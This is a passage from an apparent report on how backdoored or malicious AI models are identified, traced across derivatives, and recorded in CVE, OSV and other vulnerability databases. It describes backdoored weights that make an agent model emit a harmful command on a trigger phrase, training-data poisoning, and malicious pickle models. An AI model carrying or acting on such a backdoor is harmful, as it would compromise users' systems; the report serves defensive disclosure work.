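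Distilbert-student seems to have copies that the study did not count. Clarifai's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments* appears to be the same model on another platform. Spark NLP's page for `distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline` (2025) lists Lyubka as the original trainer and does not mention lxyuan, although the model's name suggests it came from distilbert-student. A user who saw the warning about lxyuan's model would have no obvious reason to connect it with this one.

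Researchers can often recover a missing link between models from their weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) compares two related models with others from the same family to determine which is the parent. The method identified the parent in all 37 parent-child pairs from three families of language models, even after the researchers compressed every model to eight bits per weight. With only one other model for comparison, it was right 93 to 97% of the time. It also usually recognised a merged model as a descendant of the family's original model, but it could not identify which models had been merged. *modelDNA* presents a way to estimate which models were merged, and in what proportions, from samples of the weights.

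A hub could use such methods to find unlabelled derivatives of a model found to have a backdoor. It would still have to test each one, because a derivative can share its parent's weights without keeping the backdoor. A false match could also harm an innocent developer. *modelDNA* is designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed link.

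## Which flaws in AI components can get a CVE ID

A copied or fine-tuned model can have the same problem as its parent under a different name, so warnings about the problem need an identifier that does not depend on the model's name. CVE IDs provide this for ordinary software, and flaws in the programs that load models routinely get them. A malicious model repository cannot get a CVE ID, however much harm it does. People disagree about whether a model with a backdoor in its weights can get one.

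### How the CVE Program assigns an ID

More than 530 organisations can assign CVE IDs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Each is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose published scope describes the vulnerabilities it handles. A software company's scope usually covers its own products. A security firm's scope may cover any flaw its researchers find, unless another CNA is responsible for the product. GitHub is also a CNA, and by August 2026 it had published more than 7,000 IDs that year.

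The current procedure is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August:

1. Whoever wants an ID contacts the CNA with the most fitting scope, which is often the product's maker. This CNA has the right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to assign an ID.
2. The CNA decides whether the problem is a vulnerability. If it is, the CNA should assign an ID even if no fix exists yet.
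3. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or does not reply within 72 hours, a Root takes over the decision. A Root is an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs.
4. If the Root finds that there is a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another CNA assign an ID. This may be a CNA of Last Resort, which handles cases that no other CNA takes.
5. The CNA publishes a record within 72 hours of making the ID public. The record has to name at least one affected product, describe the flaw and link to a public source about it.

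The 72-hour limit on first refusal does not apply to a flaw that is still private. If the CNA denies that a private flaw is a vulnerability, the person who asked for the ID has to use the programme's dispute process. Releasing a fix does not start a deadline either, so a record can appear long after the fix, as happened with the race condition in Diffusers.

Sometimes several CNAs each expect another to assign the ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 12 November call this the "Spider-Man" effect and describe an experiment to deal with it, called "Dibs", in which CNAs use a GitHub page to agree who will assign an ID to a public flaw that lacks one. They had settled more than ten cases this way by the meeting.

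### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker could read data, change it or stop a system from working. The definition also includes conditions or behaviour that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

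The part about security policies matters for AI libraries because whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability can depend on what the developers have promised. For example, Google's security team rejected a report about Keras's safe mode, but the Keras developers later accepted it, and the flaw became CVE-2025-9905. Under clause 4.1.1, when a product's maker decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should normally agree.

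The table applies version 4.2.0 of the rules to AI components. In the rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a choice left to the CNA. Several clause numbers have changed since version 4.0, so older articles may cite different ones.

| Case | Can it get a CVE ID? | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| A loader runs code despite a setting meant to prevent it | Yes, a CNA should assign one | 4.2.2.1 |
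| Someone creates a repository to spread malware | No | 4.1.7 |
| An attacker alters a genuine product | A CNA may assign one | 4.1.8 |
| A program has insecure default settings | Usually | 4.1.3 |
| A user turns on `trust_remote_code` and a model's code does harm | Usually not | 4.1.3.5 |
| A scanner misses a malicious file | Usually not, unless the scanner has a specific flaw or its method is fundamentally ineffective | 4.1.6 |
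| Several products contain the same flawed code | Yes, one ID for all of them | 4.2.13 |
| Several products make the same mistake in using another component | Yes, usually one for each product | 4.2.14 |
| Researchers build a flaw into a product for teaching or research | No | 4.2.18 |
| A CNA's only objection is that the product uses AI | The CNA cannot refuse for that reason | 4.2.3 |

Despite the rule against refusing a product because it uses AI, some faults in models do not qualify for an ID. Under clause 4.1.2, a problem without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. A model that gives poor medical advice may be dangerous, but a CNA would have to identify a breach of security before assigning an ID.

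### Malicious repositories and altered products

Clause 4.1.7 prohibits CNAs from treating "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability, so the fake Privacy Filter and the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency cannot get CVE IDs. HiddenLayer, which found the fake Privacy Filter, is a CNA but could not have given the repository an ID under this rule.

The exclusion makes sense for a system built around products that somebody can fix. Assigning an ID to every malicious upload would also be an enormous amount of work for CNAs. But a company that relies only on CVE records gets no warning about most of the malicious models found so far.

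CNAs have more freedom when an attacker alters a genuine product. The backdoor an attacker put into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, received CVE-2024-3094. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 apparently received no CVE ID, even though they were also altered versions of a genuine package. Clause 4.1.8 allows both outcomes and contains no guidance on how a CNA should choose.

The same would apply to models. If an attacker stole an access token and added a malicious pickle file to a well-known model, a CNA could assign an ID, and the record could list the affected commits. A CNA could not assign an ID if the attacker put the same file in a new repository with a similar name. The difference is reasonable because people who use the genuine model need to know whether they downloaded it before, during or after the attack, while the fake has no safe version to go back to.

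An attack that reuses an abandoned account name is harder to classify. Users already trust the model's address, but the repository behind it is new and malicious. A CNA might refuse an ID for the model and instead treat the hub allowing account names to be reused as the vulnerability. The rules allow IDs for flaws in online services, and they recommend assigning one when people other than the supplier need to act. Here, users would need to change the model names in their own code.

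### Insecure defaults and user choices

The current rules cover insecure defaults in more detail than the 2024 version, which had a single sentence on them. A CNA should treat a default as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly or has security effects users would not expect. The CNA may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently documented.

Before version 2.6, PyTorch loaded files without restrictions by default, which allowed direct exploitation, but its documentation warned users not to load files they did not trust. A CVE Numbering Authority could have defended either assigning a CVE ID or declining to assign one.

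Users are usually responsible for settings they change themselves. The fake Qwen2 models relied on users turning on `trust_remote_code`, and Transformers then ran the repository's code as documented. The Diffusers flaws qualified for CVE IDs because code could run even with the setting off.

It is less clear whether a race condition that Zaban and Shani found in Transformers can get a CVE ID. The user had agreed to run custom code, but the library could fetch a newer version than the one the user had reviewed. The better argument seems to be that it can, because users can reasonably rely on the library to take all of a model's files from one commit, as it normally does. A CNA could still argue that the user had accepted the risk.

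Sometimes a developer's choice puts other people at risk. If a developer writes `trust_remote_code=True` into a program and publishes it, the setting becomes a default for everyone who installs the program, and they may never see it. The flair library also turns off PyTorch's restricted loading mode for its users. These choices could count as insecure defaults in the program or library, even though Transformers and PyTorch are working correctly.

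### Scanners that miss a malicious file

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advised against assigning CVE IDs for attacks that avoid detection. One exception was a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern but failed to. Under the current wording, a CNA should look for a specific vulnerability in a scanner, or decide that the scanner's whole method is "fundamentally ineffective".

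PickleScan received several IDs in early 2025, while the older wording applied. Three of them show how difficult the distinction can be:

- **CVE-2025-1716:** Before version 0.0.21, PickleScan did not treat Python's package installer, pip, as dangerous. A model could use pip to install an attacker's package without causing a warning.
- **CVE-2025-1889:** Before version 0.0.22, it checked only files with the usual pickle extensions, so an attacker could hide a pickle file under another extension.
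- **CVE-2025-1944:** Before version 0.0.23, mismatched file names inside a ZIP archive made it stop with an error, although PyTorch could still load the model.

The ZIP error would still qualify, because it is a specific mistake in how PickleScan reads archives. The file-extension problem probably would too. A CVE ID for the missing pip entry in the denylist is harder to justify, because PickleScan was comparing functions with the list as intended.

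If every missing function counted as a vulnerability, the 133 functions that Liu and colleagues tried on four scanners could have produced several hundred CVE IDs, because scanners that do not share code need separate IDs. Most would have come with the same advice, to install the newest version.

A CVE ID for a scanner is still useful when an update fixes a serious gap. But the update does not recheck models that the old version approved, so a company also has to scan those again. The PickleScan IDs remain valid under the new wording because the CVE Program does not apply rule changes to IDs that CNAs have already assigned.

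### One mistake in several products

AI programs share many components, so CNAs often have to decide how many IDs to assign to a problem. If several products contain the same vulnerable code, they share one ID. When maintainers update a flawed dependency in their program, they should cite the dependency's ID instead of getting a new one.

If a component can be used safely but several products use it unsafely, each product needs its own CVE ID. For example, CVE-2024-34359 covers only llama-cpp-python, which did not use Jinja's sandboxed mode for chat templates.

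This probably also explains how CNAs handle pickle. A program can use pickle safely if it opens only files it created or got from a trusted source. LeRobot used pickle to read messages from anyone who could reach its server, so the vulnerability was in LeRobot. LeRobot's users would not have learned from a single ID for pickle that they were at risk.

### Whether models themselves should get IDs

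NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against giving CVE IDs to models. NVIDIA argues that most IDs proposed for models would describe something other than a vulnerability in a model. Some would describe flaws in the software around the model, such as an insecure way of loading files. Others would describe tampering, which NVIDIA thinks companies should handle with supply-chain security measures. The rest would describe properties that all models share, such as memorising some of their training data.

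NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed to do its intended job in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough for a CVE ID to help users fix it. It believes the answer to both is nearly always no. It compares a model with a database behind a badly written website. An attacker may be able to extract data by sending the database carefully chosen queries, but the database is working as designed, and the fault is in the website that passes the queries on.

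This argument is convincing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and for attacks that copy a model by querying it repeatedly. Nearly every model is vulnerable to some version of these attacks, so an ID that only recorded that one model is vulnerable would not help anyone decide what to do.

The argument works less well for malicious pickle models. NVIDIA says any ID belongs to the framework that loads the file, but the framework's developers can reply that pickle works as documented and the user chose to load an untrusted file. In that case nobody assigns an ID, because the model counts as malware and the framework has no vulnerability.

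NVIDIA allows one possible exception, when an attacker deliberately poisons training data, creating a reproducible backdoor in a particular set of weights. But it elsewhere lists tampered weights among the supply-chain problems that do not need CVE IDs. A backdoor made with poisoned data might therefore get an ID, while an identical one made by editing the weights directly, as in the Lazarus attack, might not. The attacker's method seems irrelevant to someone who has downloaded the model.

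Palo Alto Networks also thinks that the CVE system is a poor fit for attacks on models, but wants a new way to share information about them. It published a proposal on 15 January 2026, according to Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026). The proposal includes a way of classifying these attacks and calls for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The company's *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* gives part of its reasoning. It argues that attacks on models can stay hidden for a long time because most security tools are designed for software that behaves predictably.

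Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* similarly complains that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI problems makes it slower to fix them once they are discovered. That is plausible, since two teams can easily describe the same model under different names without realising it. Both companies sell security products and may benefit from a broader definition of what customers need to track. NVIDIA also has an interest, because it publishes open-weight models and would have to deal with any IDs those models received.

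### A backdoored weight file under these rules

Suppose a company publishes a model for command-line agents. An attacker steals the company's access token and uploads edited weights, which make the model write a harmful command whenever a certain phrase appears. The company discovers this a week later and restores the original weights.

A CNA could assign an ID under clause 4.1.8, because an attacker has altered a genuine product. The record could list the bad commits as affected and the restored commit as fixed, so users would know which copies to replace. Such a record would also meet NVIDIA's requirement that an ID help people fix a specific problem.

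The case for an ID may be even stronger if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned documents, because the product then contains an unintended weakness that an outsider can exploit. If an attacker instead published the backdoored model in a repository created for that purpose, a CNA would probably refuse an ID under the rule on malicious code, although that is open to argument because weights are not code in the usual sense.

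The CNA would also need reasonable evidence that the backdoor exists. A detector's warning would not be enough, because detectors often flag clean models. A demonstration would be much more convincing if the model reliably wrote the harmful command when given the phrase and never without it. The public record could omit the phrase, but that would make the claim harder for others to check.

The backdoor must also have a security impact. A harmful command from the model does damage only if an agent runs it, so the model's publisher could argue that the flaw is in the agent program, which trusts the model's output. The agent's developers could reply that an agent that never acts on the model's output would be useless. The case for a CVE ID would be weaker for a model altered to state a false fact, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration.

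The rules for assigning CVE IDs are hardest to apply to derivative models. Products share an ID if they share the vulnerable code, but fine-tuning and compression both alter the weights, so it can be unclear whether a derivative shares the original's vulnerable code. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate IDs. A popular model could therefore need hundreds of IDs, each with its own investigation. A single record would instead need a list of affected models that nobody could complete.

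Some backdoors appear only after a model is compressed, which makes it hard to identify the affected product. A CNA could reasonably name both the original and the compressed copy in the record, since someone warned only about the copy could still make another from the original.

The information-sharing centre that Palo Alto Networks wants could circulate a description of the attack before anyone knew which models it affected. That would help researchers and security teams look for similar cases. But someone who already has a model needs to know whether that particular file is affected, and the centre would face the same difficulty with derivatives. The existing CVE rules seem adequate for the original model, though no CNA seems to have had to test them on backdoored weights yet.

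### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has been trying to write guidance on AI since 2024. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), a few members began meeting after a conference that year, and the meetings gradually became regular. On 21 August the board asked for a charter so that it could vote on making these members an official working group.

The group was considering four subjects at that point. It regarded the first, vulnerabilities in AI tools, as straightforward. The second and third were whether poor output from an AI product could be a vulnerability, and whether using a model for a purpose it was not trained for could be one. Under the existing rules, neither should usually count unless there is also a breach of security. The fourth was how to record versions of an AI service that changes every day. Versions in model repositories are a little easier to record because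 each commit has a permanent identifier.

Members did not agree on the answers. A survey of members about specific cases had "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The group was also still trying to agree on how a model, a system, an architecture and parameters differ. Because CNAs make these decisions separately, such disagreement means the same flaw might get an ID from one CNA and not from another.

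The CVE Program's minutes for 8 January 2025 mention a guidance document in preparation. According to the minutes for 28 May, the document was still a draft, and members were commenting on it and planning tags to mark CVE records that concern AI.

On 1 October 2025 the group told the board that it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI. The draft focused on flaws in how programs load models and on prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions from an attacker. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the group thought that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. This view is close to NVIDIA's position and fits the records that CNAs have published. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) found that about two-thirds of the AI-related records concerned traditional flaws.

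The board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and there seems to be no public version. Later that month, attendees of a CNA workshop asked for more coverage of AI-related vulnerabilities, according to the CVE Program's minutes for 29 October. The list of changes in the August 2026 rules includes none specific to AI. CNAs therefore have to apply the general rules themselves, and those rules advise them to assign an ID if they cannot reach a clear decision.

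In 2026 the programme also had to deal with AI systems that find flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its 30 July forum on the subject, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) includes one forecast of 70,135 new CVEs for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025. Processing so many reports may have left the programme less time for guidance on flaws in models.

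### What AI companies cover

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and services. Under its policy published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025), it generally assigns IDs for vulnerabilities in software it distributes. The flaw must be exploitable, important, and found outside OpenAI's normal internal security work. OpenAI generally does not reserve IDs for flaws on its own servers, and it excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add an extra layer of protection.

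The policy also excludes what OpenAI calls model safety vulnerabilities, which involve a model's behaviour or content. Its examples are jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around usage policies, and OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels. It is unclear how OpenAI would handle a backdoor in one of its open-weight models. OpenAI distributes the weights, and the backdoor could compromise a user's computer. But the problem would show up only in the model's behaviour, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies.

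If OpenAI refused an ID for a public flaw, a Root could examine the case and have another CNA assign one. A CNA's own policy cannot override the CVE Program's rules, which do not require a flaw to be "important" to get an ID.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also received temporary CNA status in 2026 for vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. This appears to be part of a trial that the CVE Program describes in *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The companies still have to follow all the normal CNA rules. The trial covers flaws that AI discovers, so it does not settle whether flaws in AI models should get IDs.

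It is less clear whether Hugging Face is a CNA. In September 2026, CERT/CC published a notice about a flaw in Transformers, under a CVE ID, without a statement from Hugging Face. This would be a little surprising if Hugging Face had the right of first refusal for its own libraries, but it is not proof either way. The CVE Program's published list of CNAs and their scopes would settle the question.

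CNA status for Hugging Face would help most with flaws in Transformers, Diffusers and its other software. It would not automatically cover the millions of models on the hub, because a supplier's scope usually includes only products it owns, develops or maintains. Most of the models belong to other people, few of whom are likely to be CNAs. Someone who found a vulnerability in one of these models would probably have to ask a security firm with a suitable scope or a CNA of Last Resort for a CVE ID.

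## Where warnings about models are recorded, and how much they cover

A malicious model usually cannot get a CVE ID, so anyone who wants to warn others has to use a different database. The databases that security tools check most often cover software packages, and several have no way to name a model. Others accept models but contain either very few entries or thousands of unconfirmed scan results.

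### Which databases accept models

The CVE list can include a model if a CNA decides that the model has a vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) contains a copy of every CVE record. Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add details such as severity scores, as NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains. A model without a CVE ID does not appear in either place.

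OSV is both a database and a format that many other databases use, including GitHub's and PyPI's. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) requires any record that names a package to also give its ecosystem, which is the index or system the package comes from, such as PyPI. The ecosystem must be on a fixed list, which in version 1.7.5, from January 2026, includes GitHub Actions and the Linux kernel but not Hugging Face.

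This gap affects other databases too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a public collection of reports about malicious packages. It accepts reports about lookalike names and hijacked accounts, which are also problems on Hugging Face, but only for packages from ecosystems that OSV supports. GitHub copies these reports into its Advisory Database for eight package indexes, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, but none of the eight is a model hub.

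Protect AI's database lists individual Hugging Face models, but many of those it has flagged look harmless. Hugging Face's own labels also flag many models that look harmless, and someone who downloads a copy of a model from another site will not see these labels.

| Where | What it records | Can it name a model? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list and NVD | Vulnerabilities in products | Yes, but not a repository that someone created to do harm |
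| GitHub Advisory Database | Vulnerable and malicious packages | Not as a package |
| OSV | Vulnerable and malicious packages, and affected Git commits | Not as a package, but possibly by its commits |
| OpenSSF's collection | Malicious packages | No |
| Protect AI's database | Scan results for models | Yes |
| AVID | Faults in AI models, datasets and systems | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Methods of attacking AI systems | Its entries are about methods, not particular models |
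| Hugging Face's labels | Scan results for files on the hub | Yes |

### Databases made for AI

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open collection of faults in AI models, datasets and systems. It covers ethics and performance as well as security, and its categories include compromised models. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues reviewed it in March 2026 for *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and found 40 vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. They also found ten reports of specific problems: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025.

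Krawczyk and colleagues take the 2025 reports as a sign that AVID is still active. That seems generous, since they found no vulnerability entry newer than 2023. AVID has so few entries that a model's absence from it is no evidence that the model is safe.

One of the 2025 reports shows how AVID differs from the CVE list. It covers a popular Hugging Face model that classifies text as positive or negative. When users gave the model the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country, its classifications were biased for or against some countries. This fault matters to someone using the model to sort customer reviews, but it would be unlikely to qualify for a CVE ID because it doesn't let an attacker read or change anything.

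ATLAS, from the non-profit MITRE, describes the methods attackers use against AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. Krawczyk and colleagues think it is more useful than AVID for day-to-day security work, because companies can feed its entries into the systems they already use to track threats. ATLAS gives security teams a common vocabulary and can help them plan their defences, but they cannot use it to check whether a particular model they downloaded is dangerous.

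### How tools match a warning to a package

To match an advisory to an installed package, a security tool needs the package's ecosystem as well as its name and version, because packages on different indexes can share a name. Chang and Cox give the example of `zlib`, which is the name of one library on npm and a different one on PyPI.

*Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) demonstrates this with LiteLLM. Douglas made an inventory of a Python project and ran OSV's scanner on it. The scanner identified LiteLLM as a PyPI package and returned several advisories, including MAL-2026-2144, the report on the March attack. The prefix "MAL" marks records of malicious packages rather than ordinary vulnerabilities.

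Douglas tested another scanner by creating a harmless package called `reuests`, a name that an attacker had used to imitate the popular package `requests`. OSV lists every version of `reuests` as malicious, so the name was enough for a match. Matching by name would miss malware under a name nobody had reported.

The NVD uses a different naming system, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). NIST's analysts read about a vulnerability, then add the CPE names and versions of the products it affects. A security tool can compare these with the products a company has. CPE covers hardware and commercial software as well as packages, but its names don't always match those in a company's inventory. According to the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told its July forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to work out which products a flaw affects. They also cause false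 alarms that somebody has to check by hand.

### Why matching is harder for models

Most packages have version numbers that a program can put in order. If an advisory covers vLLM from 0.8.3 up to 0.14.1, a tool can determine that 0.10.0 is affected. Models usually have only commit identifiers, which don't show the order of the commits. To find the order, a tool has to look up the repository's history, which may be impossible after the hub has removed the repository. An advisory about a malicious model should therefore list every affected commit. The OSV format requires such a list for products whose versions don't fit into ranges.

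Treating commits as versions can work. Cloudsmith, a company that hosts private package collections, handles each Hugging Face repository as a package and each commit as a version, according to its *Supported Formats*. But the example in its documentation identifies a commit by seven characters, `e243b1b`, while an advisory might give all 40. A tool that compares the two as plain text would not find a match, so everyone would have to use the same form.

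Copies under other names are a more serious problem. One OSV record can list several affected packages, which would suit exact copies of a malicious file. The format also has an `upstream` field, which gives the ID of the original problem when a product inherits a flaw from another. Linux distributions use it in their own advisories about flaws in software they include. The same field could link a fine-tuned model to the backdoored original, and a GGUF copy to the fine-tuned model. Somebody would still have to find each derivative, test it and write the record.

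A model may also be missing from the inventory. When a user installs a Python package, the installer records its name and version. Downloading a model file doesn't necessarily create such a record, so most tools that list packages would leave it out. Hugging Face's download software keeps the repository's name and commit in its storage folder, and a tool could read them from there. That doesn't help if the user downloaded a GGUF file through a web browser, or copied it to another folder and renamed it.

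A checksum would still identify the renamed file, but OSV has no standard field for checksums, and changing a single byte of the file changes its checksum. Krawczyk and colleagues propose a database of traces left by attacks on AI systems, together with methods for measuring how similar a new model is to a known malicious one. These methods could find slightly altered copies, but they would probably also match some harmless models, especially those fine-tuned from the same base model.

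### Package URLs for Hugging Face models

A package URL is a line of text that identifies a package in the same way whichever tool reads it. It became an international standard in December 2025, when the standards body Ecma published it as Ecma International's *ECMA 427* (2025). Each kind of package has its own rules, and Package-URL's *PURL TYPES* includes a set for Hugging Face models. One of its examples, without an optional part at the end, is:

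`pkg:huggingface/microsoft/deberta-v3-base@559062ad13d311b87b2c455e67dcd5f1c8f65111`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `pkg:huggingface` | The package is a model on Hugging Face |
| `microsoft` | The account that owns it |
| `deberta-v3-base` | The model's name |
| The characters after `@` | The commit identifier |

The package URL includes the account name, so a fake model cannot have the same URL as the genuine one unless the attacker has taken over that name. Even then, the commit identifiers would differ. The optional part at the end can give the address of another server, such as a company's internal mirror.

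A Hugging Face package URL identifies a whole repository at one commit. If the repository has both pickle and safetensors weights, the URL doesn't show which file the user loaded. Package URLs can include a path to a folder or file, but the rules for Hugging Face don't require one.

Olandt recommended putting package URLs into software inventories so that tools can search for them directly. A company could already do this for its models, but it would also need a database that publishes warnings under the same identifiers. The OSV format makes this awkward because its package URL field is in a part of the record that also requires an approved ecosystem.

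### Filling in a record for a malicious model

Suppose an account named `northquay` uploads a model, `tinychat-1b`, on 3 March. Loading its pickle weights runs code that steals cloud credentials. The attacker changes the files twice over the next week, making three commits in total. On 12 March a researcher reports the model to Hugging Face, which disables it. The researcher then tries to write an OSV record to warn anyone who has already downloaded it.

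| Field | What the researcher would enter | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | 1.7.5 | Yes |
| `id` | An identifier from a database | No, because CVE, GitHub and OpenSSF would not issue one for this model |
| `published` and `modified` | The dates of the record | Yes |
| `summary` and `details` | What the file does, and advice to delete it and replace credentials | Yes |
| `aliases` | IDs for the same problem in other databases | Probably empty |
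| `severity` | A CVSS score | Possible, but users should delete the model whatever the score |
| `ecosystem` | Hugging Face | No, because it is not on the approved list |
| `name` | `northquay/tinychat-1b` | Only with an approved ecosystem |
| `purl` | `pkg:huggingface/northquay/tinychat-1b` | Only with an approved ecosystem |
| `ranges` | The repository's Git address, and its first commit under `introduced` | Yes |
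| `fixed`, within `ranges` | The first safe commit | No, because there isn't one |
| `versions` | The three commit identifiers | Yes, if the researcher saved them before the hub disabled the model |
| `references` and `credits` | A link to the full report, and the researcher's name | Yes |
| `database_specific` | A checksum of each malicious file | Yes, but other tools may not know how to read it |

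The format doesn't require a record to name a package, so the researcher could leave out the ecosystem, name and package URL and identify the model by its Git address and commits. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* explains that records can refer to commits as well as package versions. But a tool that searches by ecosystem and name would miss this record, and most users would not know which commit they had. There seems to be no published OSV record that identifies a Hugging Face model this way.

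The missing identifier is a bigger obstacle, since a record cannot be valid without one. A new database could register its own prefix, as about 45 others have done, or the maintainers of the OSV format could add Hugging Face to the list of ecosystems. With Hugging Face on the list, OpenSSF could accept `tinychat-1b` under its existing rules, and existing tools would need only modest changes to search for it. Adding Hugging Face would probably be the easiest way to get warnings about malicious models to the people who need them.

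It would also make false reports more damaging. GitHub publishes malware advisories without human review because a delay of several days would help an attacker who is stealing passwords. To reduce mistakes, it stops an import if the number of new advisories exceeds a set limit, and it can withdraw a whole batch at once. Even so, GitHub has found records with no description or no usable version, and some that their submitters later withdrew. Feeding every flag from a model scanner into this system would send developers warnings about thousands of ordinary models. Only cases that a person has confirmed, such as the four models that Ali and Case describe as real malware, should go in.

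### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri tried to measure how well the CVE list covers AI by classifying about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. A group of AI agents did the sorting, with one agent proposing a category for each record and another criticising its choice. They put about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, into one of two AI categories:

- About 1.05% of all records, or 1,340, described traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, such as a bug in a library.
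- About 0.52%, or 670, described attacks that exploit how AI itself works, such as poisoning or prompt injection. The agents matched these to a NIST list of attack types and found that some types had few records.

These counts are approximate. Nearly all the records are unrelated to AI, so even a low error rate could inflate the counts substantially. If the agents had wrongly put one in 200 of the unrelated records into an AI category, those errors would make up about 630 of the 2,000. Maugeri calls for more detailed CVE write-ups and recommends that future studies also use outside sources such as the full advisories.

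The 1.57% is a share of the CVE list, so it doesn't measure what proportion of AI flaws get a CVE ID. Malicious models would be missing from the list even if every CNA followed the rules. Few records cover attacks on AI itself, possibly because researchers rarely find such flaws in specific products, CNAs reject them, or people report them elsewhere.

### Security problems that developers discuss

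In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar, who also traced flagged models through public code, studied what developers write about security. They began with 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one like and one download. They then followed links from the models' pages to GitHub and collected about 2.2 million discussions from both sites, including bug reports and proposed code changes.

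Only about 1% of these contained an obvious security word such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", so the researchers labelled several hundred discussions by hand and trained a small language model to recognise the rest. They found 312,868 discussions that appeared to be about security, or 14% of the total. About 97% came from GitHub, so the study mostly covers software projects connected with models rather than the models themselves.

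Only 320 of the discussions were linked to a CVE ID. Nguyen and colleagues report this share as less than 0.1%, though it is just over 0.1%. They contrast it with the rapid growth in discussions and conclude that developers' posts describe many problems that the CVE system doesn't capture.

There is probably such a gap, but 0.1% is a poor measure of it. When the researchers read 753 of the discussions closely, the most common theme was incompatible software, at 35%. A typical example was a program that crashed because it didn't recognise a file type. A crash can be a vulnerability if an attacker can cause it, but most of these sound like ordinary bugs. Another 24% concerned dependencies, often old packages with flaws that someone had already reported. A project that uses such a package has a real problem, but it does not need a new CVE ID.

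Several discussions can also be about one problem. After the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, users worked out what had happened in a GitHub thread with more than 150 comments and reactions, and developers of other programs that used the library opened their own threads. Each thread would count separately.

The classifier also labelled some unrelated discussions as being about security. While choosing discussions to read, the researchers discarded 116, or 13.3%, for this reason, including one about analysing malware logs. If the same error rate applied to the whole collection, about 42,000 discussions would not belong in it. This estimate is rough because about half the sample came from Hugging Face, compared with less than 3% of the collection.

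Some of the 320 linked discussions refer to old vulnerabilities, so the total is not a count of newly reported ones. One was a request to update llama-cpp-python because of the chat template flaw CVE-2024-34359. A better estimate would require grouping the discussions by flaw, removing flaws that don't qualify for a CVE ID, and checking the CVE list for the rest, since a flaw may have an ID that nobody mentioned in the discussion.

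The study gives stronger evidence that warnings often appear in discussions before they reach a database. The researchers cite earlier work in which formal disclosure took up to 392 days. But on Hugging Face, derivatives had fewer security discussions than base models, with an average of 1.69 each compared with 2.55. Google's base model `gemma-2b` had 80 discussions of all kinds, while one fine-tuned version had three. Someone who uses a little-known derivative is therefore less likely to find a warning on its page, even if users have already discussed the problem on the base model's page.

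### The National Vulnerability Database's new priorities

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every CVE record. NIST (2026) explains that the number of new records rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and was nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Its analysts completed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog growing since early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

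NIST now gives priority to three groups:

- vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to CISA
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", which includes programs with special privileges or direct access to networks and computing resources

Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and does not schedule work on them. It did the same with unfinished records from before 1 March 2026, and will return to those only if it has time. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to complete a particular record. NIST has also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the CNA has provided one.

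For an AI package, the effect depends on which database a company's tools use. A tool that relies on CPE names from the NVD may miss a flaw in a less common package, because NIST may never add the name. OSV and GitHub's database let a tool match the package by its PyPI name without waiting for NIST, so companies that check their Python packages this way may notice little difference.

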